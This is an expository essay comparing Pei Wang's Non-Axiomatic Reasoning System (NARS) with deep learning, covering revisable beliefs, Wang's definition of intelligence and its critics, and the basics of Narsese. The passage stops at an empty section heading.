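# Non-axiomatic reasoning systems as a route to general intelligence, compared with deep learning

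## What a non-axiomatic reasoning system is

A non-axiomatic reasoning system is a computer program that reasons by explicit rules and treats every belief about the world as open to revision. Each belief summarises the program's experience so far, and later experience can strengthen, weaken or overturn it. The best-known example is NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has developed over four decades as a design for general-purpose artificial intelligence. Its supporters offer it as an alternative to deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, which trains a many-layered neural network on a large body of data before the network is used.

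### Axioms and experience

An axiom is a premise that a system accepts as true and never revises. Wang, in *Three Fundamental Misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence* (2007), gives an axiomatic system three properties: it starts from a fixed set of true axioms, it applies a fixed set of rules that derive only truths from truths, and its axioms and conclusions never contradict one another. Such a system is closed, because everything it can conclude already follows from the axioms and rules its designer gave it.

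Suppose an axiomatic system has axioms stating that the corner bakery opens every weekday and that Monday is a weekday. It validly deduces that the bakery will be open on Monday. If the bakery is closed one Monday, that observation contradicts the theorem, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so someone outside the system has to rewrite the axioms.

A non-axiomatic system starts from a record of experience rather than axioms, such as twenty weekday visits to a shop that was open every time. Like the axiomatic system, it expects bread on Monday. After the locked door, the shop has been open on twenty of twenty-one visits, or about 95 per cent, and the system continues with a slightly weaker belief. Twenty more locked doors would bring the figure below half. NARS also keeps a second number for how much evidence lies behind the first. The system has no record of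 public holidays, but it can use what neighbouring shops did to give a weak answer about one, where the axiomatic system could give none.

Non-axiomatic reasoning uses a different standard of validity from classical logic, in which a valid rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang calls a rule valid if the degree of truth it gives a conclusion properly measures the support that the premises provide. Generalising from examples, which is invalid in classical logic, can be valid under this standard, but no conclusion is guaranteed to be true.

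Wang places most of AI's reasoning systems between two extremes, pure-axiomatic and non-axiomatic. A "pure-axiomatic" system needs axioms that cover its whole domain, enough storage, and a procedure that settles any question in finite time, and only limited areas of mathematics meet those conditions. "Semi-axiomatic" systems relax only some of these requirements. *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (Wang, 2021) cites logics that revise default conclusions in light of new evidence, and systems that use probability theory or fuzzy logic to handle uncertainty. Wang argues for dropping all the requirements together because the problems these systems treat one by one have a common cause, too little knowledge and too few resources, and because the separate solutions conflict, each having its own idea of validity.

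That is a reasonable argument about design, though it leaves open whether the unified system does any particular job as well as the specialised ones. NARS is also not the only reasoning system with revisable beliefs. In the 2007 paper, Wang also counts nonmonotonic logics, whose conclusions new facts can cancel, and reasoning systems that can learn as "open" systems. NARS differs in that it can revise any belief about the world, and its design assumes from the start that time and memory are short.

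The inference rules in NARS are a fixed part of the program, and Wang acknowledges that its basic steps follow predetermined algorithms. Its flexibility comes from how those small steps combine while the system runs. The word "non-axiomatic" covers only claims about the world, so it does not apply to the rules, which a critic could fairly call axioms. The rules make no claim about bakeries, for example, so no experience of bakeries could refute them.

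Wang drew the distinction partly to answer an argument against AI. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent axiomatic system that includes enough arithmetic has a true statement it cannot prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas concluded in 1961 that no machine could match the human mind, since people can see that the statement is true. Wang replied that Gödel's proof depends on all three properties of an axiomatic system. A program that keeps taking in new premises, draws plausible conclusions and may hold contradictory beliefs lacks those properties, so nobody can construct such a statement for it. This reply removes a supposed barrier for open systems generally, so it gives no special reason to favor NARS.

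### The history of NARS and its community

The ideas behind non-axiomatic reasoning systems predate the name. Wang became interested in AI as an undergraduate at Peking University in the early 1980s, when no one on the department's faculty worked on it, and wrote a master's thesis in 1986 on a reasoning system that could handle uncertainty. That summer Wang joined a team translating Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* into Chinese, and then wrote to Hofstadter. They found a surprising overlap in their research, and in 1991 Wang moved to Hofstadter's group at Indiana University. In the resulting doctoral dissertation, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System*, Wang (1995) recalls more than ten years of work "without major signs of acceptance from the AI community".

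According to the version numbers in *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, a 1993 technical report described NARS 2.2 and Wang's dissertation described NARS 3.0. Wang worked at AI companies for some years before joining Temple University in 2001. *Rigid Flexibility* (Wang, 2006) was the first book-length account of NARS, covering the theory, the logic and the program as of version 4.3. *Non-Axiomatic Logic* (2013) concentrated on the logic, abbreviated NAL. Its second edition (Wang, 2025) expanded the lecture notes in the 2013 book into a 360-page textbook.

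NARS became an open-source project, OpenNARS, in January 2008. Its developers now sometimes call it "OpenNARS for Research" to distinguish it from OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), which Patrick Hammer, then a doctoral student in Wang's team, and Tony Lofthouse introduced in 2020. ONA is a new program written in C. According to OpenNARS, it takes its logic from the older program and its event handling and control of processing from three other experimental systems. Its developers made firm decisions where the research version had kept options open, and accepted small departures from that version as a result. Most published experiments use ONA, so their scores are mainly evidence about that implementation and should be applied to the theory behind it with some caution.

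Few people work on non-axiomatic reasoning systems. The Temple AGI Team's website lists Wang, five doctoral students and three former ones. In March 2025 ONA's code had 97 stars on GitHub, a software site where users star projects that interest them. Users write to NARS in Narsese, a formal language dense with brackets and arrows. Seamus Brady, an independent researcher in Dublin who maintains a variant of ONA, argues in *DriftScript* (2026) that the difficulty of reading and writing Narsese limits adoption beyond specialists. In *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) try to get around this difficulty by proposing to train language models to turn English into formal statements that ONA can run.

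The approach has relatives, such as AERA, an architecture for controlling machinery. AERA's designers wrote in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) that the view of cognition in NARS was very similar to their own, and that they hoped to compare the two systems by experiment. Still, much of the work on NARS comes from the people who built it, so comparisons they ran themselves call for some care.

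### What "general" means

Wang helped to found the research field of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?* (2014), Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson complain that AI and cognitive science both set out to understand intelligence, then almost abandoned that aim for narrower subjects. The AGI label marked a return to it. Wang and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel edited an early collection titled *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2007, and the first AGI conference followed in 2008. Wang writes in a course syllabus, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), that the field's members treat AI as one problem and not as a collection of loosely related ones. In this sense, "AGI" names a research programme that can include very weak systems.

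Most people now use the term for a level of achievement, but they define that level in many ways. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) groups the one-sentence definitions into three families and criticizes each. Comparisons with human intelligence lack a formal baseline. Universal problem-solving is impossible or, in weaker readings, trivial. Definitions based on general learning face the objection that success at learning depends on which problems the learner meets. Wang's own definition, adaptation with too little knowledge and too few resources, is closest to the learning family, and the same objection applies to it, since the bakery's record is useful only while the bakery's future resembles its past. Wang accepts this. In *A Logical Model of Intelligence*, Wang (2025) describes "relative rationality", by which a conclusion is sound if it is the best the system could reach with the knowledge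 and time it had. Whether this standard is enough for "general intelligence" is a large part of the disagreement with deep learning, where people usually judge systems by what they can do.

In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) surveyed 84 cognitive architectures, or designs for a whole mind, and named NARS among the few that explicitly pursue AGI. They left out deep learning because they judged that it served practical problems and offered no unified framework. That judgement predates large language models and would be hard to make in the same terms today.

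### Neural networks and reinforcement learning

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Numbers that stand for the input pass through many layers, and each layer multiplies them by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear step before handing on the result. Training consists of finding good weights. A training program feeds in an example, measures the error *L* in the output, works out for each weight *w* how the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

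*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over a very large number of examples. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the basic task is to predict the next word. Developers usually then train the model further to make it useful in conversation.

After training, developers usually freeze the network's weights and release it. Wang describes this as two algorithms in succession. The first learns from data and produces a "model", which is itself an algorithm that solves the practical problem. The network therefore needs special arrangements to learn during use, whereas people learn while they work.

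If a user tells a language model that the bakery now closes on Mondays, the model can use the fact for the rest of the conversation. Researchers call this in-context learning because it relies on the input and doesn't change the weights. The next conversation begins without the fact unless other software has saved a note and supplies it again. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) classes such saved notes as attachments to a frozen network, distinct from a picture of the world that the network itself keeps up to date. Developers can also train the weights further on the new fact, but the network's other skills depend on the same weights, and it may lose an older skill if the retraining is careless, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting.

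Reinforcement learning starts from rewards. An agent tries actions, receives a number that says how well things went, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that pay. In its simplest form the method called Q-learning keeps a table with one entry, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for each action *a* in each situation *s*. The entry estimates the reward that the agent can expect in the long run, and after every move the program corrects it:

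*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [ *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and the "max" is the highest entry for that situation. The discount *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The bracket is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate *α* is the fraction of that error to correct. If *α* is 0.1 and an entry starts at zero, a final reward of 1 raises the estimate to 0.1, and a second raises it to 0.19.

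Q-learning updates its table after every move, so it needs no separate training phase. In that respect it is closer to NARS than a frozen language model is, and it is a natural comparison for NARS in experiments. Its weakness is that it treats each table entry separately, so what it learns about one situation does not carry over to similar ones. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which lets the agent apply what it learns to similar situations but brings back the problems of shared weights. Wang groups reinforcement learning with the rest of mainstream machine learning because it too optimises a single function for a given problem, in this case the policy that chooses the actions.

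### The points of comparison

The comparison between NARS and deep learning depends on three abilities. *Learning from experience* means that what happens to a system while it is working changes what it does later. *Incremental updating* means learning from one new observation with little computation, without reprocessing old data or damaging unrelated knowledge. *Generalisation* means dealing sensibly with cases the system has never met.

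A system can learn from experience, update incrementally or generalise without doing all three. A Q-learning table learns from experience and updates incrementally, but it cannot generalise. A frozen language model generalises widely from its training but retains nothing from one conversation to the next. NARS aims to do all three with a single set of inference rules, because its design treats learning and reasoning as one process. Whether it does so to a useful degree is an empirical question.

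The evidence varies widely in kind. Conceptual arguments about what intelligence requires can show that a design is coherent, but hardly that it works. Formal analysis can establish exactly what a rule does with given evidence. Controlled experiments, most of which compare ONA with Q-learning in small games and grid worlds, measure how fast a system learns and how it copes when the rules change, but the worlds are tiny. Tests of how neural networks take in new facts after training and handle unfamiliar tasks from a few examples bear on whether NARS proponents' criticism of deep learning still holds. Applied projects with partners such as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the network-equipment company Cisco use NARS in realistic settings, but usually alongside neural networks, which makes it hard to tell which part produced the result.

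## The argument that intelligence is adaptation with too little knowledge and resources

The theory behind NARS starts from a definition of intelligence as adaptation "with insufficient knowledge and resources". *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) gives this definition, and Wang has used much the same wording since 1995. Wang calls it a working definition because it states what a research project is trying to build, whereas a dictionary definition records how people already use a word. Wang judges working definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a good one stays close to ordinary usage, draws a sharp boundary, leads to fruitful research and is simple.

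Many AI researchers define intelligence by the problems a system can solve. Wang thinks this confuses a skill with the ability to acquire skills. Among people, a high score on an intelligence test suggests a good learner, because people start life with similar abilities. An engineer could build a machine that scores well on the same test and cannot learn anything else. Wang looks instead for a principle that connects everything a system has experienced with everything it does. In Wang's notation, *P* is the sequence of a system's perceptions and *A* the sequence of its actions. A human *H* and a computer *C* are alike in the relevant sense if

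*A*<sub>H</sub> = *F*<sub>H</sub>(*P*<sub>H</sub>), *A*<sub>C</sub> = *F*<sub>C</sub>(*P*<sub>C</sub>), and *F*<sub>C</sub> ≈ *F*<sub>H</sub>

To count as intelligent, a machine only has to match a person in the relation *F*. If its experience is nothing like a person's, it will not behave like a person.

### The steps of the argument

Wang does not number the steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

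1. People count as intelligent largely because they cope with problems for which they have no reliable method, or no time to apply one.
2. Any system that works in the ordinary world faces the same conditions. Its capacity is finite, new tasks can arrive at any moment, and nobody can list in advance what it will meet.
3. Under these conditions no answer is certain to be correct or the best possible.
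4. Some answers are still better than others. The best is the one that makes the fullest use of past experience and of the time available.
5. A fixed procedure cannot keep finding that answer, because its designer or training program settled what it does before the new experience arrived.
6. An intelligent system therefore has to learn while it works, and has to put together its response to each problem from what it knows and can afford to do at that moment.

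Wang concludes that designers of a general-purpose system should assume from the start that it will have too little knowledge and too few resources. On this view, deep learning makes the opposite assumption, because someone has to supply enough data and computing time before the system starts work. Wang puts the contrast more mildly, writing that NARS does not really compete with techniques made for particular problems, and that nobody should choose it for a job that already has an efficient solution.

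Few people would dispute that real systems have limits or that certainty is impossible. The weak points are the claim about fixed procedures and the inference from "a system must cope with these conditions" to "its designer must build the system around them".

### Finite, real-time and open

Wang breaks the assumption down into three requirements, and each has consequences for design.

A system is *finite* if its speed and memory stay roughly constant over any period. Every computer is finite in this sense, but Wang also requires an intelligent system to manage its limited speed and memory itself. *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives the example of saving a file to a full disk, where the user, not the computer, decides what to delete. An intelligent system would have to decide for itself what to forget and what to leave unexamined.

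Working in *real time* means that new tasks arrive while the system is busy, each with a deadline or some urgency, and that answers lose value as time passes. An ordinary algorithm that needs three seconds gives no answer to a user who can wait only two, and no better answer to a user who can wait seven. A real-time system needs to produce a rough answer early and then improve it, so it must break the work into small steps and be able to stop after any of them.

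An *open* system accepts any content in a form it can read, including information that contradicts its beliefs and requests beyond its present skills. Such a system cannot be limited to a fixed list of tasks, and it cannot have axioms, because a new observation may conflict with any belief.

The word "insufficient" is stronger than "limited". A pocket calculator has very limited resources, but they are enough for every sum it accepts, and it rejects all other input. Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, had already proposed "bounded rationality", the idea that people make reasonable choices without considering every consequence. Wang credits Simon's influence but argues that a system could satisfy Simon's idea by taking on only what it can handle, as a calculator does. The computer scientist Stuart Russell came closer with "bounded optimality", the most successful behaviour that the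 available information and computing power allow. Wang objects that Russell's formal version selects one program from a given set, while a system with insufficient knowledge has to build its programs from smaller parts as it runs.

Wang says the shortage of knowledge and time exists when a system begins a task, in response to the objection that a system which solves a problem must have had enough of both. In a 2025 introduction to NARS, Wang adds that the shortage persists even after the system has given an answer, because more evidence or time could still change that answer. The assumption describes a system's overall situation, so an intelligent system can have plenty of easy tasks.

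### Relative rationality

If no answer is certain, people need another way to judge whether a system reasoned well. Relative rationality is the standard of judging a conclusion by the knowledge and resources the system had when it reached it. Suppose a driver who has heard of no closure takes the usual road to the airport and finds it closed. The choice was rational even though it failed, while another driver who picked a road at random and got through was only lucky.

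Wang also defines adaptation by the attempt to use past experience, not by whether the attempt succeeds. If the future differs greatly from the past, a system's adjustments may make matters worse, but they still count as adaptive. Adaptation in this sense happens within the lifetime of one system. Evolution does not count, because its variations arise without regard to experience and selection acts on them afterwards.

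On this account, the opposite of intelligence is an ability that never changes, such as an animal's instinct or a conventional computer program. Wang argues that intelligence has an advantage where conditions change, but slowly enough for past experience to remain useful. In a stable environment, an instinctive system is usually simpler and more efficient, and in a completely unpredictable one, nothing works.

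Relative rationality judges a system against its own knowledge and resources, so a program with poor inference rules might draw feeble conclusions from rich experience and still be doing the best it can. Showing that its rules are poor requires comparing it with another system that had the same experience and computing time. Wang considers one system more intelligent than another if it acquires knowledge in more forms, reorganises it in more complicated ways or adapts more efficiently. But a system can lead on one of these criteria and trail on another, and Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that being able to compare things does not guarantee a scale on which to measure them. The definition therefore does not rank NARS against a neural network, which has to be done by experiment.

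### Why a fixed algorithm is supposed to fail

Wang contrasts intelligence with computation in the textbook sense. To solve a problem by computation, someone specifies the correct output for each input, finds an algorithm that produces it, and runs the algorithm. The method fails if nobody can specify the right outputs, if nobody has an algorithm, or if the algorithm needs more time or memory than the system has. People deal with problems like these every day, though imperfectly.

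Machine learning removes part of the difficulty, since a training program can find an algorithm that no human could write. Wang replies that a truly novel problem has no training data either. Once training ends, the learned algorithm has the same weaknesses as a hand-written one. Its running time on a given input is fixed, and later experience does not change what it does.

NARS is itself a program built from fixed steps, but Wang argues that it has no algorithm for any class of problem. The system combines those steps anew for each problem, according to what is in its memory and how much time it has, and the same sequence may never occur again. If a user asks the same question twice, the system may reach the second answer differently because its memory has changed in the meantime. A person could still write down afterwards what NARS did in a single case.

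Wang's description of NARS is fair, but it depends on what counts as "the problem". If someone restored the program's entire memory and replayed the same inputs at the same moments, it would do the same thing again, as any program would. A language model also fits the description if the problem is only the user's question. Its answer depends on everything else in its input, including earlier messages and any documents, so the same question can lead to different answers in different conversations. The two systems differ in how long past inputs affect their answers, since a frozen network keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends.

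### Function approximation and self-organisation

*Different Conceptions of Learning* (2016), by Wang and Xiang Li of the Temple group, describes the disagreement as one between two ideas of learning, and Wang returned to it in 2021. In mainstream machine learning, learning means approximating a function. The training program receives examples (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>), …, (*x*<sub>n</sub>, *y*<sub>n</sub>) and searches a very flexible family of functions for an *f* that makes each *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) close to *y*<sub>i</sub>. The aim is for *f* to be accurate on new inputs too. Learning produces one function, as it does in reinforcement learning, and ends when that function is good enough.

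Learning in NARS has no final product. New experience adds beliefs, merges evidence, builds new concepts from old ones and changes which of them get the system's attention. The system uses the same steps to answer questions and choose actions. Wang and Li call this self-organisation. It implies three criticisms of deep learning: training is a separate phase, the task is fixed, and learning needs a large amount of data.

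The charge that training is a separate phase is accurate for most networks in use. Hammer and Lofthouse (2021), in *State of AI at the dawn of 2021*, compare training before release with evolution. A firefly can recognise and catch its prey without learning how, because it evolved that ability. They argue that self-driving cars are similar, since developers train the components in advance and expect them to work right away. Animals that learn during their lives can also deal with circumstances that evolution did not prepare them for, and Hammer and Lofthouse want AI to do the same.

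The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't settle the matter in NARS's favour. If training plays the part of evolution, an animal's learning should be compared with what a network can do after training, and in-context learning is at least a candidate for that comparison. Hammer and Lofthouse wrote in January 2021 that no commonly available assistant could both remember and reason about arbitrary information in different contexts. That was reasonable at the time, but assistants that combine a language model with saved notes have made it outdated.

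The description "fixed task" fits some networks much better than others. A network that sorts photographs of skin lesions has one task. A language model also has one basic training objective, but its input can describe almost any task. Such a model still computes a single function, but we can infer little from this about the range of things it can do, because the function's input can include the instructions.

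Hammer and Lofthouse make a sharper version of this complaint about reinforcement learning. An animal that is hungry today may be thirsty tomorrow. An agent that has learned only which actions earn food has to learn again when the reward becomes water, even in familiar surroundings. If it had learned what its actions lead to, it could use the same knowledge for either need. Hammer and Lofthouse therefore want beliefs kept separate from goals, as they are in NARS. The most common kind of reinforcement learning does have this weakness, but in the "model-based" kind the agent also learns to predict the consequences of its actions, and a neural network can make those predictions. The argument therefore supports a way of organising knowledge that both NARS and deep learning can use.

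Wang wrote in 2019 that deep learning has trouble when information arrives piece by piece and the system has to learn from it immediately. In 2021, Wang's evidence was partly that researchers had coined terms such as one-shot learning, transfer learning, online learning and lifelong learning. Each names something that people do routinely and that standard training lacks. The terms are good evidence that the standard method started out without these abilities, but weak evidence that nobody can add them, since they also name fields in which people have been adding them. The amount of data a network needs in training also differs from the amount a trained network needs for its next task, and some trained networks can now manage an unfamiliar task from a handful of examples.

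Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defended deep reinforcement learning on similar grounds. Wang had objected that many machine-learning algorithms aim at optimal solutions, which a system short of knowledge cannot have. Crosby and Shevlin replied that the proofs of optimality depend on assumptions that rarely hold in practice, such as that the agent can observe everything relevant, and that the systems actually use approximations. They described the field's goal as lifelong, cumulative and open-ended learning, and admitted that it was a long way off. Their reply narrows the disagreement with Wang about aims, but the disagreement about methods remains.

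### Does the assumption have to be built in?

Even if intelligence requires a system to cope with too little knowledge and too few resources, it doesn't follow that someone has to design the system around that requirement. Evolution produced human brains that cope with both shortages, although it is not intelligent by Wang's definition and was not guided by a theory of insufficient resources. Similarly, a training process that rewarded a network for handling many unfamiliar tasks with limited memory and time might produce a network that behaves as if it had been designed for insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang partly concedes this, writing that NARS is not necessarily the only way to implement the definition.

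Wang could answer that such a network would have only a fixed skill at coping, which might fail in situations unlike its training. This is a serious worry, but NARS also has a fixed part, which includes its inference rules, grammar and control routines. Wang separates this "meta-level" fairly sharply from the "object-level" of beliefs, goals and skills, which comes mostly from experience. A frozen language model has a comparable division between its fixed weights and its changing input.

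The fixed part of NARS is small, and people can examine it rule by rule. The fixed part of a language model consists of billions of numbers that encode a great deal of knowledge about the world, some of it out of date. NARS is therefore much easier to analyse, but it could be much worse at a task at first because it starts with almost no knowledge. Experiments are needed to show which fixed part handles novelty better.

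A trained network has a finite number of weights, limited input length and limited computing power. Wang's distinction between "limited" and "insufficient" knowledge and resources is meant to exclude most such systems, on the grounds that their resources are enough for whatever they attempt. *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes most AI systems as unable to accept conflicting information or tasks beyond their current ability. Today's language models accept both, and in that sense are quite open. If a user gives a model two contradictory reports, or a problem it cannot solve, it will attempt an answer, though the answer may well be wrong.

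A language model does less well on the other requirements. When a conversation outgrows the input limit, the software around the model, rather than the model itself, usually decides what to drop or summarise. The model does about the same amount of computing for each word it produces, however urgent the request, although many models can now spend more or less time reasoning before they answer. Whether a language model counts as adaptive depends partly on whether you judge the network alone or together with the software that saves notes for it. Wang's definition covers any "information-processing system", so there is no obvious reason to judge the network alone.

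### Is the definition too narrow?

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published Wang's article in 2019, then an issue of commentaries with a response from Wang in 2020. According to Hammer and Lofthouse, the journal invited 110 experts to comment, including researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain. They also report that Wang's definition attracted the most agreement in a related survey of 567 people, although some respondents rejected the limit on resources or the need to adapt in real time. The survey shows which definition people find plausible, but it offers little guidance on how to build an intelligent system.

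Crosby and Shevlin, who work on animal and machine intelligence, accepted that coping with scarcity is a key mark of intelligence but thought the definition left out two kinds of intelligent system. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it hardly ever runs short. Their example is a bee, which navigates using landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light on cloudy days, and a running record of its own speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" does one difficult thing superbly and copes badly with everything else, like a brilliant composer who cannot reliably get fed or dressed. They proposed that the definition give more weight to the difficulty of the tasks a system can solve.

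Wang can partly answer the bee example, since the assumption concerns a system's overall situation and not each task. Crosby and Shevlin anticipated this reply and asked the reader to imagine an expert with ample knowledge in every domain. Wang would have to call such an expert unintelligent, or at least say that it no longer needs its intelligence, which most people would find odd. The composer is an easier case for Wang, because writing a new symphony is a problem without a known procedure.

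An older version of the objection comes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. In 2007 they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and called adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent merely because they had resources to spare, and that no one would consider a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. Their ideal agent, Hutter's AIXI, has unlimited computing power. It considers every computable account of its environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

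Wang replied that a system with unlimited resources and a system with scarce ones are different in kind, and that giving the second more resources would not necessarily turn it into the first. Wang added that every intelligence test has a time limit, and that people don't usually regard trying every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem. This argument is persuasive as advice to designers, because nobody can build AIXI, but it is less convincing against the thought experiment. A machine that quickly solved every problem people gave it would strike most people as highly intelligent, however it worked.

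AI researchers often complain of an "AI effect", in which people stop calling a problem a matter of intelligence as soon as a computer can solve it. Wang thinks people are right to stop, because under his definition a problem needs intelligence only until there is a reliable method for solving it. After that, computation is enough. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, counts this explanation in the definition's favour. However, a company that wants its problems solved has little reason to care about the distinction, and will think that a definition that treats reliable success as the end of intelligence measures the wrong thing.

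*John McCarthy's Definition of Intelligence* (Sutton, 2020) endorses the AI pioneer's view that intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, added that a system has goals if an observer finds it more useful to understand it through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. The owner of a thermostat thinks of it as trying to keep the room warm, while the person repairing it thinks about its parts. This definition does not require knowledge or resources to be scarce, so a network with frozen weights could meet it.

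Sutton does not champion language models, however. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called reinforcement learning "basic AI" and contrasted its aim of understanding the world with the approach of large language models. Others who define general intelligence by achievement go much further than Sutton. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a commentary in *Nature* in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that existing AI systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They and Wang could agree on exactly what a language model does and still disagree on whether it has general intelligence.

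In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020), Peter Stone, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, objected to having a single definition at all. He accepted Wang's as "a" definition, well matched to the NARS project, but not as "the" definition. He also argued that it fails on exactness, one of Carnap's criteria that Wang had used to support it, because readers need two and a half pages of explanation to learn what "insufficient" and "adapt" mean in the one-sentence version. Wang does say that other working definitions have value, but also presents this one as better than its rivals. Rapaport's narrower complaint, in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2020), was that Wang had offered a theory of intelligence, not a definition of AI as a field.

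Thórisson, one of AERA's designers, was the most favorable of these commentators, calling the definition the most important yet proposed and taking its core to be the handling of novelty. A system short of knowledge cannot look up what to do, so it has to create new sequences of actions, or new programs, which conventional software cannot do. But Thórisson found "adaptation" too loose, since sand poured into a bucket adapts to its shape, and proposed "discretionarily constrained adaptation" instead. This means that the system or someone else can impose arbitrary conditions on how it adapts, such as doing the dishes before noon or without breaking any. Wang has kept the original definition, including in the 2021 paper and the 2025 introduction.

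### One assumption, several designs

Eric Nivel, Thórisson and their colleagues had already adopted Wang's assumption when they designed AERA. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, they call it one of the anchors of their work and derive requirements from it. The system must learn and plan continually, incrementally and in real time. It must also learn, plan and direct its attention simultaneously, because the world keeps changing while it works. They expect such a system to make a "best effort", not to behave optimally.

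Unlike NARS, whose inference rules stay the same, AERA begins with a small "seed" of code and rewrites much of its own program as it gathers experience. Its designers also allow specialised components for jobs such as speech recognition and machine vision, because they consider purpose-built solutions more efficient for well-defined jobs. A system could therefore take Wang's assumption seriously and still include neural networks.

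Reinforcement learning has its own version of the assumption. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, a programme that Sutton helped to write, describes AI as the problem of maximising reward while continually sensing and acting, "with limited computation", in a world vastly more complex than the agent. Its agents are meant to be long-lived and learn as they go. Wang would object to a single reward signal, but most of these conditions are similar to his.

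People who start from much the same premise have arrived at a logic, a self-rewriting control program and agents that learn from reward, so the premise can't decide between these designs. A designer can use it to work out which demands a system will face if it has to work for years in changing surroundings, and it gives good reason to doubt any design that ignores those demands. But it cannot establish that NARS's rules get enough out of a short experience to be useful, or that a neural network will never learn to do the same.

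Experiments can test Wang's account, which predicts that specialised systems will do better where conditions stay the same and adaptive ones will do better where conditions change but keep some regularity. Hammer and Lofthouse add that a fair test of an agent's generality must keep its settings fixed and add up its scores across all domains, because retuning it for each domain amounts to measuring a series of special-purpose agents. Researchers should expect specialists to beat the general agent in most domains.

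## How the logic turns experience into revisable beliefs

NARS has no axioms, so it decides what to believe, and how firmly, using two numbers attached to each belief. Its logic, NAL, gives simple arithmetic rules for calculating them, and these rules determine how much a single observation can change a belief.

### Statements and their meaning

The simplest kind of belief in Narsese looks like this:

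swan → bird

The arrow stands for *inheritance* and means roughly "is a kind of". Inheritance passes along a chain, so if swans are birds and birds are animals, then swans are animals. It need not hold in reverse, since not all birds are swans. Curly brackets mark a proper name, as in {Lily} → swan. Square brackets turn an adjective into a kind, so swan → [white] means swans are white things. As Brady explains, a complete Narsese sentence also has a punctuation mark and, optionally, the two numbers. A full stop marks a belief, a question mark a question and an exclamation mark a goal.

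Brady divides the logic into nine levels. The lowest two deal with inheritance and similarity, the next four with compound ideas and if–then statements, the seventh and eighth with time, actions and goals, and the ninth with self-monitoring. The lowest level is enough to show how NARS handles evidence.

This is a term logic, which descends from Aristotle's syllogisms. Modern mathematical logic would write "for every *x*, if *x* is a swan, then *x* is a bird", which requires the writer to start from individual things. Funakoshi (2022), in *Non-Axiomatic Term Logic*, reviewed Wang's logic from outside the project and proposed a different one inspired by it. Funakoshi counts the simpler form of term logic as an advantage, because it is often unclear what to treat as an individual and what to treat as a property.

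In NARS, the meaning of a word like "swan" is the set of relations that connect it to other terms in the system's experience, whereas in most formal systems the designer specifies the meaning. If that experience contains only {Lily} → swan and swan → bird, then "swan" means only something that includes Lily and is a kind of bird. The more specific terms related to a word are its *extension*, and the more general ones are its *intension*. Both grow with experience, so the same word would have different meanings in two copies of NARS with different histories, and neither would quite match what a person means by it.

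*A General Theory of Intelligence* argues that words can help define each other without circularity, as many ordinary words such as "big" and "small" do. A definition is circular only if it tries to reduce each word to the other. In principle the meaning of any word could involve every other word, but a system with little time consults only a few relations at once. This argument deals with the endless regress, but it does not connect the words to actual swans. For that, the system needs sensors or a reliable informant.

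Wang summarises *Concept-Centered Knowledge Representation*, a 2025 paper with Thórisson, as the claim that NARS is "neither symbolic nor subsymbolic". Symbolic AI programs manipulate discrete tokens whose meaning their programmers have fixed. In a subsymbolic system, such as a neural network, meaning is spread over many numbers that usually stand for nothing individually. The terms in NARS look like symbols, but they gradually gain meaning from experience, through many relations. Each relation is a sentence that a person can read, unlike a network's weights. In *Concept-Centered Representation*, a 2022 lecture in Stockholm, Wang, Hammer and Johansson describe numerical vectors, inference rules and data structures as equivalent in principle for formalising a system like NARS.

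Funakoshi's criticism suggests that NARS is in practice closer to the symbolic side. Its inference steps replace one term with another only when the two match exactly or when the system has an explicit belief that they are similar. A new copy of NARS treats "swan" and "cygnet" as no more related than "swan" and "teapot", whereas a trained language model already represents the first pair as similar. To make the reasoning less brittle, Funakoshi proposes giving each term an embedding, a list of numbers learned from data that is similar for related words.

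### Counting evidence

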